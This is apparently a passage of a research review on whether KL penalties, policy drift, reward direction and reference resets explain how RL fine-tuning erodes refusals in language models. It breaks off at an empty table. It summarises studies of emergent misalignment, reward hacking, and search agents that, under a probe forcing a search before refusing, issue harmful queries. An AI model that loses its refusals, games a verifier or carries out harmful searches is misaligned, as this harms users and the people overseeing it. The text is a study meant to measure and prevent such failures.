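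Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran such a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on subtly harmful answers in one of four domains (code, law, medicine or security), using 5,400 examples per domain, and added a KL penalty towards the original model on the training examples only. A judge model scored answers to general questions and to new questions in the training domain, counting an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent. The results below are averages over the four domains.

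| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

A KL coefficient of 0.03 reduced misbehaviour on general questions by more than 40% while barely affecting what the model learned in the training domain. For the code data alone, misbehaviour fell from 4.0% to 0.5%. So the penalty protected behaviour on prompts it did not cover, and did more than slow all learning equally. This is the best support here for the idea that limiting drift on the task protects other behaviour. At 0.1 and above, most of the protection came with a large loss of the trained behaviour.

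Each figure comes from a single run, and Kaczér and colleagues give results by coefficient without reporting how far each model drifted, so we can't tell whether misbehaviour rose smoothly with drift. The penalty may also have worked by suppressing the harmful content of the data, and the tasks in outcome-rewarded RL contain no such content. Tests on a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results at a coefficient of 0.1, where the misbehaviour rate for legal data fell from 40.8% to 5.8%.

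A KL penalty with the same coefficient of 0.1 stopped the model from learning some harmless tasks. One set of arithmetic exercises gave the usual symbols new meanings, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After training, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems without the penalty, but 1% or fewer with it. The penalty did no harm when the symbols kept their ordinary meanings. It also didn't prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The score there rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to obstruct learning more on tasks that contradict what the model has already learned than on tasks that are only unfamiliar. Contradictory tasks may be less common in outcome-rewarded RL, because it can only reinforce answers that the policy already sometimes produces.

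Kaczér and colleagues also tried a few KL coefficients in RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics, where its accuracy before training was 66.3%. The final accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 90.7% with no penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1. The study measured only mathematics. Testing the trained models on harmful requests as well would have come close to the missing experiment.

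Stopping training early also limits how far a model moves. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They trained each open model for 43 updates and saved a checkpoint every few updates. To test for misbehaviour, they had the model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge model scored the completions.

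Only two of the 12 open models became broadly misaligned in both runs, and each of those models had more than 200 billion parameters. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93.3% of the task at the eighth update. Its alignment was almost unchanged at that point, then fell sharply.

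This order of events fits a distance account if the model kept drifting after it had mostly learned the task. But Schreiber and Goldstein tracked training steps and task progress rather than KL, so other changes late in training could be responsible. Their criterion for a safe checkpoint is also lenient, because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. In GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints are unavailable, they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance, as a distance account would also predict.

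How much of the task the models learned before misbehaving depended on the data. When they learned to give reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the task progress, and no run could avoid this while keeping 90% of the task performance. This is less surprising because the test included questions about harm and safety that overlap with bad medical advice. RL might leave less room for overtraining than supervised training does, because GRPO's reward signal disappears once every attempt at a question succeeds, while supervised training can keep pushing the model towards the exact wording of its examples.

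### From forgetting to refusals

The forgetting curves are smooth partly because they average many small gains and losses. A general-knowledge benchmark tests thousands of separate facts, and a model can lose a few at a time. A refusal, however, can depend on a single choice at the start of the response, so its probability may stay high for a while and then drop quickly.

Suppose that a model refuses a request 99% of the time, and that each nat of task drift lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1. The refusal rate would fall to 93% after 2 nats, 64% after 4 and 20% after 6. A sweep whose runs all ended below 2 nats would show almost no refusal loss, and a straight line through its results would badly underestimate the loss at 6. Requests differ in how firmly a model refuses them, so the average over a large set would fall more gradually. Still, the sharp decline in DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests that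 a quadratic fitted to forgetting may have the wrong shape for safety behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift on the new task because nobody can list everything a model might forget. That reason does not apply to refusals, because an experimenter can directly measure drift in refusal contexts. Task drift still matters as a possible cause of refusal loss and as a quantity that a developer can limit during ordinary training.

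Even if drift predicts the loss of refusals, limiting drift may not prevent that loss. The results with oracle labels and with a KL penalty on harmful data are evidence that an intervention can work, but the first comes from a toy network and the second from supervised training. The penalty's protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a small amount of further training without the penalty can produce broad misalignment. Other methods can also limit misalignment. Mixing in 5% of selected harmless examples reduced misbehaviour on general questions by about 94% and had little effect on what the model learned in the training domain, so a model can learn the task without most of the misbehaviour elsewhere.

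Refusals can also survive when other behaviour deteriorates. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code. On a deception test where higher scores are better, the insecure-code version scored 26.9% and the secure-code version 50.0%. Schreiber and Goldstein found that some behaviours changed more than others in the open models too. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs and broader alignment in seven, and the average correlation with task progress was 0.62 for truthfulness and 0.07 for broader alignment. A curve for knowledge, honesty or general misbehaviour is therefore a poor guide to the drift at which refusals would begin to fall.

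## Whether the direction of drift matters more than its size

Two runs can drift equally far and lose very different numbers of refusals. Suppose a training prompt combines a trivia question with a mildly harmful request, and the reward depends only on the trivia answer. The model can then answer the question correctly and still refuse the harmful part. The starting policy answers correctly 20% of the time and refuses 20% of the time.

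The final refusal rate depends on how much these two groups of responses overlap. If the model never answers the question when it refuses, refusals never earn a reward, and full optimisation removes them all. If refusing is independent of answering correctly, a fifth of the correct responses contain a refusal, so the refusal rate stays at 20%. If the model answers correctly only when it refuses, the refusal rate rises to 100%. The drift is 1.609 nats in all three cases, as it was for the search agent, because it depends only on the starting success rate.

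The next table gives the refusal rate at the optimum for several KL coefficients.

| β | Drift (nats) | Refusals never succeed | Refusal independent of success | Only refusals succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 14.9% | 20% | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 8.8% | 20% | 64.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.452 | 0.7% | 20% | 97.4% |
| approaching 0 | 1.609 | 0% | 20% | 100% |

An experimenter who ran only the first of these tasks would get the misleading rising curve described earlier.

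### Covariance between reward and refusal

With a 0/1 reward, the change in refusals has a simple form. Let p be the success rate before training and q the rate after it. Let a₁ be the refusal rate among successful responses and a₀ the rate among unsuccessful ones. Both stay fixed at the optimum, because equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities. The refusal rate therefore goes from p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀ to q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀, and

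change in refusal rate = (q − p) × (a₁ − a₀).

The first factor depends on how far training goes, and the second gives the direction. When refusals never succeed, a₁ is 0 and a₀ is 0.25, so full optimisation changes the refusal rate by 0.8 × (−0.25), a fall of 20 percentage points. An experimenter can estimate a₁ and a₀ before any RL by sampling attempts at the training tasks and measuring the refusal rate among successes and among failures.

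Cho and colleagues prove a version for rewards of any size. Let s be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and let w = exp(r/β) be the factor by which the reweighting formula multiplies a response's probability. Then

change in safety rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the starting policy supplies both the covariance and the average. The covariance is positive if safe responses tend to earn more than unsafe ones, and negative if they earn less. Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the absolute change, but their proof gives an exact equality, including the sign.

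For a small amount of drift and a 0/1 reward, the rule for refusals becomes

change in refusal rate ≈ ρ × √( 2b(1 − b) × drift ),

where b is the starting refusal rate and ρ is the correlation between success and refusal under the starting policy. In the three cases above, ρ is −0.25, 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality covers the worst case, in which ρ is 1 or −1. Two tasks with correlations of −0.5 and −0.05 would differ tenfold in refusal loss at the same drift. Size and direction both matter here, since the formula multiplies one by the other. The drift hypothesis could still work well in practice if most task rewards had a similar correlation with refusal, and would fail if the correlation varied widely or changed sign.

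*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a similar first-order rule for any objective that the reward does not measure. Weaker optimisation shrinks the change but does not alter its sign. In general, this holds only near the starting policy, because the covariance can change during training. The sign stays fixed with a 0/1 reward but may change with partial credit.

Suppose that 5% of responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, 20% decline politely and earn 0.2 for good formatting, and 75% earn nothing. The average reward is 0.09, so declining earns more than average, and at β = 1 the rate of declining rises slightly, to 21.6%. At β = 0.2 it falls to 6.2%, because most responses are now correct, which raises the average reward far above 0.2.

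### What the theory leaves out

Cho and colleagues suggest that well-designed rewards, such as those that give no reward outside the target task, make success and safety statistically independent, so their covariance is zero. This is more plausible for safety than for refusal. Almost any response to an arithmetic question is safe, whether right or wrong, so safety has little chance to vary with the reward. But a refusal of the same question can never match the correct answer. If the starting policy sometimes declines harmless tasks, RL should make it decline them less often. It is an open question whether this change spreads to harmful requests.

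When independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case limit, which is that the change in safety can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. To calculate this divergence, one takes the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the starting policy. Suppose that every response clearly succeeds or fails. Full optimisation multiplies the probability of each success by 1/p and of each failure by zero. The divergence is then p × (1/p)² − 1, and the limit on the change is

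√( 1/p − 1 ).

When the starting success rate p is below one half, the limit is above 100 percentage points and so doesn't restrict the change in refusal rate. At p = 0.2, for example, the limit is 2, or 200 points. At p = 0.9 it allows a change of 33 points, but the exact formula shows that the refusal rate can't change by more than the success rate does, and the success rate can rise by at most 10 points.

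Like the reweighting formula, these results do not cover harmful prompts that are absent from training, which are the ones that refusal tests use. Any change there comes through the parameters that all prompts share. A small update along the gradient of the task reward changes the refusal rate on a harmful request by approximately

step size × ( gradient of the refusal rate · gradient of the task reward ),

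where the dot is an inner product. The result is negative if the parameter changes that improve trivia answers also make refusals less likely. The KL penalty has no influence on the first update, because its gradient is zero at the starting policy. It acts only once the policy has moved, by pulling it back.

Moya and colleagues analyse this kind of spillover for reward hacking. In their account, wrong answers that pass the verifier can become more likely relative to correct ones in two ways. The reward reinforces them directly, and an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also happen to favour the accepted wrong ones. They call the second effect leakage, and it can be positive or negative. A refusal of an untrained request earns no reward, so only an effect like leakage could change it. The theory doesn't determine the sign of that effect, so it has to be found by experiment.

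### Reversing the reward

*Safety Instincts* comes closest to changing the direction while keeping the rest of the training the same. Its reward is higher when the model is more certain of each token it writes, meaning that entropy is lower. Among Llama-3.1-8B's responses to attacks, safe ones had an average entropy of 0.48 and harmful ones 1.16. Rewarding certainty therefore favours refusals without anyone labelling responses as safe.

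Training used GRPO on unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset. Two control runs used a random reward and a reward for uncertainty. The test combined 100 harmful requests with 20 attack methods, and the table shows the share each model resisted.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Certainty | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Uncertainty | 72.1% | 76.3% |

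Reversing the reward reversed the effect on safety in both models, which is good evidence that direction matters. But *Safety Instincts* does not give the KL divergence of each run, so the runs cannot be compared at equal drift. The random reward may have moved the policy very little. Some of the safety loss under the uncertainty reward may also be general damage to the model, since Qwen's score on the MATH problems fell from 66.3% to 56.2%.

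The sweep mentioned earlier, in which weaker KL penalties gave more safety, used this certainty reward. At intermediate penalties, the model resisted 98.3% of attacks (β = 0.005) and 99.1% (β = 0.001). If the model was Llama-3.1-8B, as the matching 99.1% suggests, even the strongest penalty (β = 0.01) left it about 9 points safer than before RL. The weakest penalty produced the most refusals but also the largest loss of general skill, with scores falling by 5.6 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and 3.7 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Applying a relationship between distance and forgetting to refusals would therefore give the wrong sign here, because refusals increased as general skill declined.

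These prompts included harmful requests, so the reward acted directly on refusals. The effect could be much weaker in outcome-rewarded RL, where the reward usually does not act on refusals directly.

A penalty on distance from the starting model restrains good and bad changes alike. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that in supervised fine-tuning of two model families, larger KL coefficients generally brought alignment closer to its starting level, whether fine-tuning had made it worse or better. Models trained by RL with verifiable rewards changed comparatively little from checkpoint to checkpoint. In the *Safety Instincts* sweep, a stronger penalty also held back an improvement. A developer who raises the KL coefficient to protect refusals is assuming that training would otherwise reduce them.

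### Rewards for mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ordinary task rewards push against refusals. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RL on mathematics or code, using some models they had trained and some from other groups. For supervised training, they used two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks. One judge model marked each response as harmful or not, and another scored it from 0 to 4.

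Across all the RL runs, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). Across the two supervised models, it rose by 24.8 points. But the RL models differed greatly from one another, as shown by their results on I-BeaverTails, which supplied 1,000 of the prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
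| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

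Weighting the results on all five benchmarks by their number of prompts reproduces the overall 3.2-point fall in harmful responses. That fall comes entirely from the two runs that began from the mathematics model, where harmful responses fell by an average of 14.6 points. In the other four runs, they rose by an average of 2.4 points. The mathematics model gave harmful responses to most of the I-BeaverTails prompts before RL, so it had few refusals to lose. The 32-billion-parameter instruct model is a better test of refusal loss, and its harmful responses on I-BeaverTails rose by more than half. That increase is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in sampling the prompts. On the other four benchmarks, the same model's rate changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction.

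The mathematics model's improvement may not come from refusing more often. Under GRPO, its rate of harmful responses on I-BeaverTails fell by 10 points, but its average harmfulness score barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.86. The judge used to measure the rate had instructions to ignore vague or very short harmful content. A model that became less coherent on requests outside mathematics could therefore appear safer without refusing more often.

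Direction is also hard to separate from distance in the comparison with supervised training. RL raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the supervised models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On a harder set from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, RL raised accuracy from 13.3% to 16.7%, and the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The RL model had learned much less and may have drifted much less. Cho and colleagues do not report drift for any model, so either direction or distance could explain their results.

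These runs did not sweep the KL coefficient either. The training details list 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the coefficient changed along with model size. The runs weaken the claim that outcome-rewarded RL always destroys refusals. They give less support to the stronger claim that training with a checkable reward does not affect safety, because the instruct models trained on mathematics became somewhat more harmful on the largest benchmark.

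### Search agents that act before refusing

Cho and colleagues tested models without tools, so they could not have detected a habit of acting before refusing. Yang and colleagues looked for this habit in search agents trained from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the agents using GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The training questions were harmless trivia, and the agents searched either a local copy of Wikipedia or the web.

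The reward depended on the agent's steps as well as its final answer. A correct answer scored 1 if the agent had reasoned, searched and answered in the required order, and 0.8 if it had not. A wrong answer in the required order scored 0.2, or 0.3 if the search results contained the right answer. Because the agent got a small reward for the act of searching, these runs are a less pure case of outcome-rewarded RL, and some of the habit may come from this bonus rather than from rewarding correct answers.

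The agents still refused plain harmful requests after RL. A judge model scored refusals from 0 to 100, and the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 91.8 before RL to 92.5 after it with local search, and from 95.8 to 91.1 with web search. The trained agent typically refused in words, then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. The judge also scored search safety, or how harmless each query was. The agents did worse on this measure, even on these plain requests, with Qwen scoring 72.3 and Llama 41.3 using local search.

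Yang and colleagues then used a simple probe that made the agent search before it could refuse. In four versions of the probe, Qwen's search safety fell from 72.3 to between 22.7 and 38.8. The fall to 22.7 is the 68.6% drop that they report as their main result. The abstract describes this drop as relative to the model before RL, but it is relative to the same trained agent without the probe. The model before RL scored only about 36 or 37 under the probe, so much of the drop comes from forcing a search.

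The part due to RL is smaller. Averaged over the four versions, the trained Qwen agent scored about 30 for search safety, compared with roughly 37 for the starting model. Its refusal scores ranged from 71.5 to 79.4, compared with 75.3 for the starting model. This comparison is rough, because the starting model's score may come from a different mix of versions. Yang and colleagues report that every safety measure fell further in the RL models. But in these scores, RL changed what the agent searched for much more than how strongly it refused, so a test that counted only refusals could miss most of the damage.

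The probe also reduced search safety in the larger models. Under GRPO with web search, it fell from 22.8 to 8.8 in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 51.0 to 31.5 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The 14-billion-parameter model already issued many harmful queries without the probe, so model size alone does not predict the problem.

To look for a cause inside the models, Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal states at the moment of opening a search. They defined a direction as the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless searches. In Qwen, moving the starting model's state along this direction raised search safety under the probe from 36.1 to 64.5, so the direction does affect the queries. By the stated definition, adding the direction should make queries more harmful, so the sign convention probably changed somewhere in the work. Qwen's direction was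 also nearly at right angles to one that earlier research had linked to refusal, which would explain how an agent can keep its refusals while its searches become more harmful.

Over 200 updates of GRPO, trivia accuracy rose, search safety under the probe fell, and the models' states moved about two and a half times as far towards the harmful end as those of the starting models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward for queries that closely follow the question. Such queries help with trivia, but on a harmful request they reproduce the harmful content. This plausibly explains how a harmless task could push in a harmful direction. But the policy also drifted further with each update, and without KL measurements across different rewards, the experiment can't establish that direction matters more than distance.

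### Correcting the direction

A penalty on one direction requires information that the task reward and the KL divergence do not contain. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for reward hacking. They show that no correction based only on the training record, including a penalty on the size of policy changes, can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without risking the correct ones. In their experiment with a deliberately weak verifier, they supplied the missing information by checking accepted answers for correctness. They then adjusted each update to make the wrong answers less likely, removing the part of the adjustment that would have changed progress on the reward. When they checked every accepted answer, 97.2% of answers on test prompts were correct. When they checked a quarter, 95.2% were correct, compared with 2.2% under ordinary GRPO.

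Yang and colleagues took their extra information from the starting model's internal states. For each search during training, a frozen copy of the starting model read the text up to that point, and a program measured how far its state lay towards the harmful end of the search direction. The reward became

task reward − λ × max( 0, projection ),

where the projection is that measurement and λ, the weight of the penalty, was 16. A query on the harmless side incurred no penalty. Only 9.7% of Qwen's training queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. At λ = 16, such a query cost 0.64, or almost two thirds of the reward for a correct answer. The penalty acted mainly at the beginning of Qwen's training, and by the fiftieth update fewer than 1% of queries triggered it.

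After 200 updates on harmless questions, search safety under the probe was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the starting models' 37.0 and 22.5. Trivia accuracy fell very little. So the penalty appears to have prevented the damage that RL would otherwise have caused, but the agents remained unsafe under the probe because the starting models already were.

The KL coefficient complicates the comparison. The main runs used a coefficient of 0.001 and 512 questions per update, while the runs with the new penalty used 0.01 and 32. Yang and colleagues do not state the settings of the baseline without the new penalty. If it came from the main runs, the protected agents also had a KL penalty ten times as strong and trained on a sixteenth as many questions in 200 updates. Either difference could have kept them closer to the starting model.

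A control run with a randomly chosen direction helps with this problem, though not in the way Yang and colleagues intended. None of its 30,016 training queries had a positive projection onto that direction, so the penalty on the direction was never active and the run was ordinary RL. With 32 questions per update and five attempts at each, 200 updates would produce 32,000 attempts. The query count is close to that, which suggests that the run used the same settings as the protected agents, including the KL coefficient of 0.01. It regained no search safety, so the stronger KL penalty probably did not protect the agents, although each configuration was run only once.

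The same run cannot show that the choice of direction matters, because it never penalised movement in the random direction. Yang and colleagues argue that harmless queries fall on the negative side of any random direction, but reversing the random vector would have put them all on the positive side. A run with the reversed vector, and with λ adjusted to match the average penalty, would test whether an equally strong penalty in an unrelated direction also restores search safety.

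## Resetting the reference model

Lowering the KL coefficient β lets the policy move further from the starting policy, but it also weakens the penalty's effect on every update. If two runs in a sweep lose different numbers of refusals, either change could be the cause. A reference reset lets the policy move further without changing β. The experimenter trains against the starting policy, either for a fixed number of updates or until the reward levels off, and then copies the policy's current weights into the reference. The penalty is then zero because the policy and its reference are identical. Training continues with the same β, and the policy moves away from its new reference until reward and penalty balance again.

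The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in total if the reference model stays fixed, but only how far it can move in each round if the reference is reset between rounds.

### Repeated rounds and the optimum

Suppose that each round lasts long enough for the policy to reach the optimum. By the formula for a single round, the first round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second does the same to the result. After k rounds the policy is therefore

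π_k(y) = π_start(y) × exp( k × r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing β by k in the single-round formula gives exactly the same policy. So k converged rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

With a 0/1 reward, each round adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. For the search agent that starts with a 20% success rate, β = 1 gives these results:

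| Rounds completed | Success rate | Drift from the starting policy (nats) | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.930 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 1.266 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 1.452 | 0.018 |

After three rounds the agent has drifted 0.930 nats from the starting model, but a training log that records KL from the current reference would show 0.085, less than at the end of the first round. The logged values for the three rounds add up to 0.315 nats, about a third of the actual drift, because KL divergences along a path do not sum to the divergence between its ends.

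Resets can also weaken a refusal that a fixed reference would protect. Suppose the training prompts include a harmful request that the starting policy refuses 95% of the time. Learning the task also pushes the policy towards compliance with this request, and the penalty balances this push once the log-odds of refusal have fallen by 1 from the reference's value. With a fixed reference, the refusal rate settles at 87.5%. After a reset, the reference refuses only 87.5% of the time, so the same push lowers the rate to 72.0% in the second round and, after another reset, to 48.6% in the third.

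These examples need a large coefficient. At β = 0.1, a single round takes the search agent to within 0.002 nats of the maximum drift, so resets can add almost nothing at the optimum. If resets make a difference at the small coefficients developers normally use, the cause must be unfinished training, drift that earns no reward, or a change in how the optimisation proceeds.

### NVIDIA's prolonged training

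*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long training run at NVIDIA that relied on resets and used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. The researchers trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Programs scored the answers, with partial credit for code, puzzles and instruction following.

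The team kept a small KL penalty because it made training more stable and stopped the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. But they observed that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss as training went on, which shrank the updates. They reset the reference model to fix this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, makes the stronger claim that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason.

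Liu and colleagues did not reset on a fixed timetable. They intervened when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and often changed other settings too:

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial settings, without instruction-following data | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated its answers |
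| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, and 32 attempts per question instead of 16 | Scores and response lengths rose |
| 8 | Doubled the context window to 16,000 tokens, and returned to 16 attempts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

The abstract reports gains over the original model of 14.7% in mathematics (15.7% in the results section), 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had not followed even on easy problems.

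The gains came from the whole recipe, so they can't be credited to the resets alone. The step from run 1 to run 2 is the cleanest comparison because the training settings stayed the same. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. However, each "hard reset" also cleared the state of the optimiser, AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to set the direction and size of each weight change. Clearing stale averages could restore stability by itself, and no experiment in *Scaling Up RL* separates this effect from that of changing the reference model. The timing also makes the resets' effect harder to judge, because scores that have just fallen may partly recover anyway.

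There is also reason to doubt that the penalty was holding the policy back. In GRPO with the usual k3 penalty in the loss, the weight on each token's log probability is roughly

A + β × ( w − 1 ),

where A is the advantage and w is the same ratio of reference to current probability as in k3. This follows the expression in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, leaving out the correction for old samples. Advantages are typically around 1 in size after GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. At β = 0.0001, the penalty reaches 1 only for a token that the reference policy considers about 10,000 times as likely as the current policy does. For a token that the current policy has come to favour, w is between 0 and 1, and the penalty contributes at most 0.0001.

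A few extreme tokens might still produce large penalties, especially during the sudden jumps in KL that Liu and colleagues saw. Or the KL term may have dominated the loss's value but not its gradient. Advantages within a group average zero, so the reward term adds little to the loss's value even when it is changing the policy a lot.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets worked only by relaxing the penalty, a smaller coefficient should work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the same Reddit summarisation task as Ono and colleagues, again with a proxy and a gold reward model. They replaced the reference model every 200 updates and do not mention restarting the optimiser.

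The gold model preferred Pythia 1B's summaries to the reference summaries in 62.2% of cases with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets. Resets also raised the rate from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but not for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers tuned β separately for each method. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference model and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, and none of the values tried with the fixed model matched the result with resets.

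A more exact test kept the starting policy as the reference but reduced the coefficient to β/i in round i. If each round converges, the β/k result implies that this schedule has the same optimum as resetting after every round. The schedule did better than a constant coefficient but worse than the resets. Ackermann and colleagues also compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. At update 1,200, during or just after the sixth round, the proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

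They attribute the difference to the optimisation. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the policy settled in a flatter region, where small changes to its weights reduced the reward less. The proxy reward model was also more accurate on the policy's outputs there, so it was a better guide at the start of each new round. Longer rounds generally helped, which fits this account.

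Resets did not always win. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, a fixed penalty beat resets for Qwen2.5 3B (52.8% against 49.2%). For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the process three times from the initial fine-tuning, and resets won once. All these runs used learned reward models rather than checkable answers.

Even so, the summarisation results bear on the drift hypothesis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that changing β moved training along a single curve of gold reward against drift. Resets appear to move it off that curve. Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum and similar reward during training produced policies that differed on something the training reward did not measure. The training reward does not measure refusals of harmful requests either. Policies that behave the same on the training prompts can have different weights,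 and so can respond differently to other prompts. Refusal loss may therefore depend on the path training takes as well as on where it ends.

### References that move gradually

A moving-average reference spreads the reset over many small steps. In the method of Zhang and Ba, after every 10 training steps the new reference weights are

η × old reference weights + (1 − η) × current policy weights,

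with η = 0.99. If η were 1, the reference would never move, and if it were 0, there would be a full reset every 10 steps.

For their search agent, this change alone raised the average score over seven question sets from 31.2% to 34.8%, with gains of 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points on every set. The larger gain they report, 35.6% over GRPO, also includes the effect of the top-k estimate of KL. On six mathematics benchmarks, they credit the moving reference with raising average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.8%. They still needed a small KL penalty to keep training from collapsing, so a moving reference seems to keep some of a penalty's stability while letting the policy move further from the starting model.

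Updating the reference also hides drift from the training log. Each update, made every 10 steps, closes 1% of the gap between the policy and the reference. If the policy's weights move at a constant speed and the penalty is too weak to slow them much, the gap stops growing when 1% of it equals the distance the policy moves in 10 steps. The reference then trails the policy by about 1,000 training steps. The logged KL levels off, as Zhang and Ba's analysis also predicts, while the policy keeps moving.

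This matters more in longer runs. If the policy moved at constant speed, the reference would have covered only about a fifth of the policy's distance from the start after 500 steps, so it would still act much like a fixed one. After 5,000 steps, the policy would be about five times as far from its starting weights as from the reference. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so the KL from the starting model would be about 25 times the logged value.

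Some methods with "reset" in their name do not loosen the tie to the starting policy. In Elastic Reset, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, the trainer periodically replaces the policy itself with a moving average of its weights, then restarts that average from the starting policy. This should tend to pull the policy back towards earlier versions. Anyone using a library's reset option needs to check whether it changes the policy or the reference.

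### Adding resets to the refusal experiment

Resets can vary total drift at a fixed β only if β is large, as in the β = 1 example, and each round is long enough for training to converge.

The experiment needs four arms, or versions of the training run. They share the first round, so they branch from the same checkpoint. Each arm trains for the same total number of updates, here four rounds' worth. The last two columns give the ideal result for the search agent at β = 1.

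| Arm | What changes after the first round | Final success rate | Final drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | Nothing | 40.5% | 0.109 |
| Reset | A copy of the policy replaces the reference after rounds 1 and 2; the optimiser state stays | 83.4% | 0.930 |
| Optimiser restart | The experimenter clears the optimiser state after rounds 1 and 2; the reference stays | 40.5% | 0.109 |
| Return | As in the reset arm for three rounds, then the starting policy becomes the reference again | 40.5% | 0.109 |

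The return arm ends where it does because the optimum depends on the reference and the KL coefficient, not on the policy at the start of the round. A fifth arm that replaces the reference and clears the optimiser's state would reproduce NVIDIA's hard reset and show whether the two changes interact.

The explanations of refusal loss make different predictions for these arms:

| Arm | Distance from the start | Direction of the reward | Tool-calling habit |
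|---|---|---|---|
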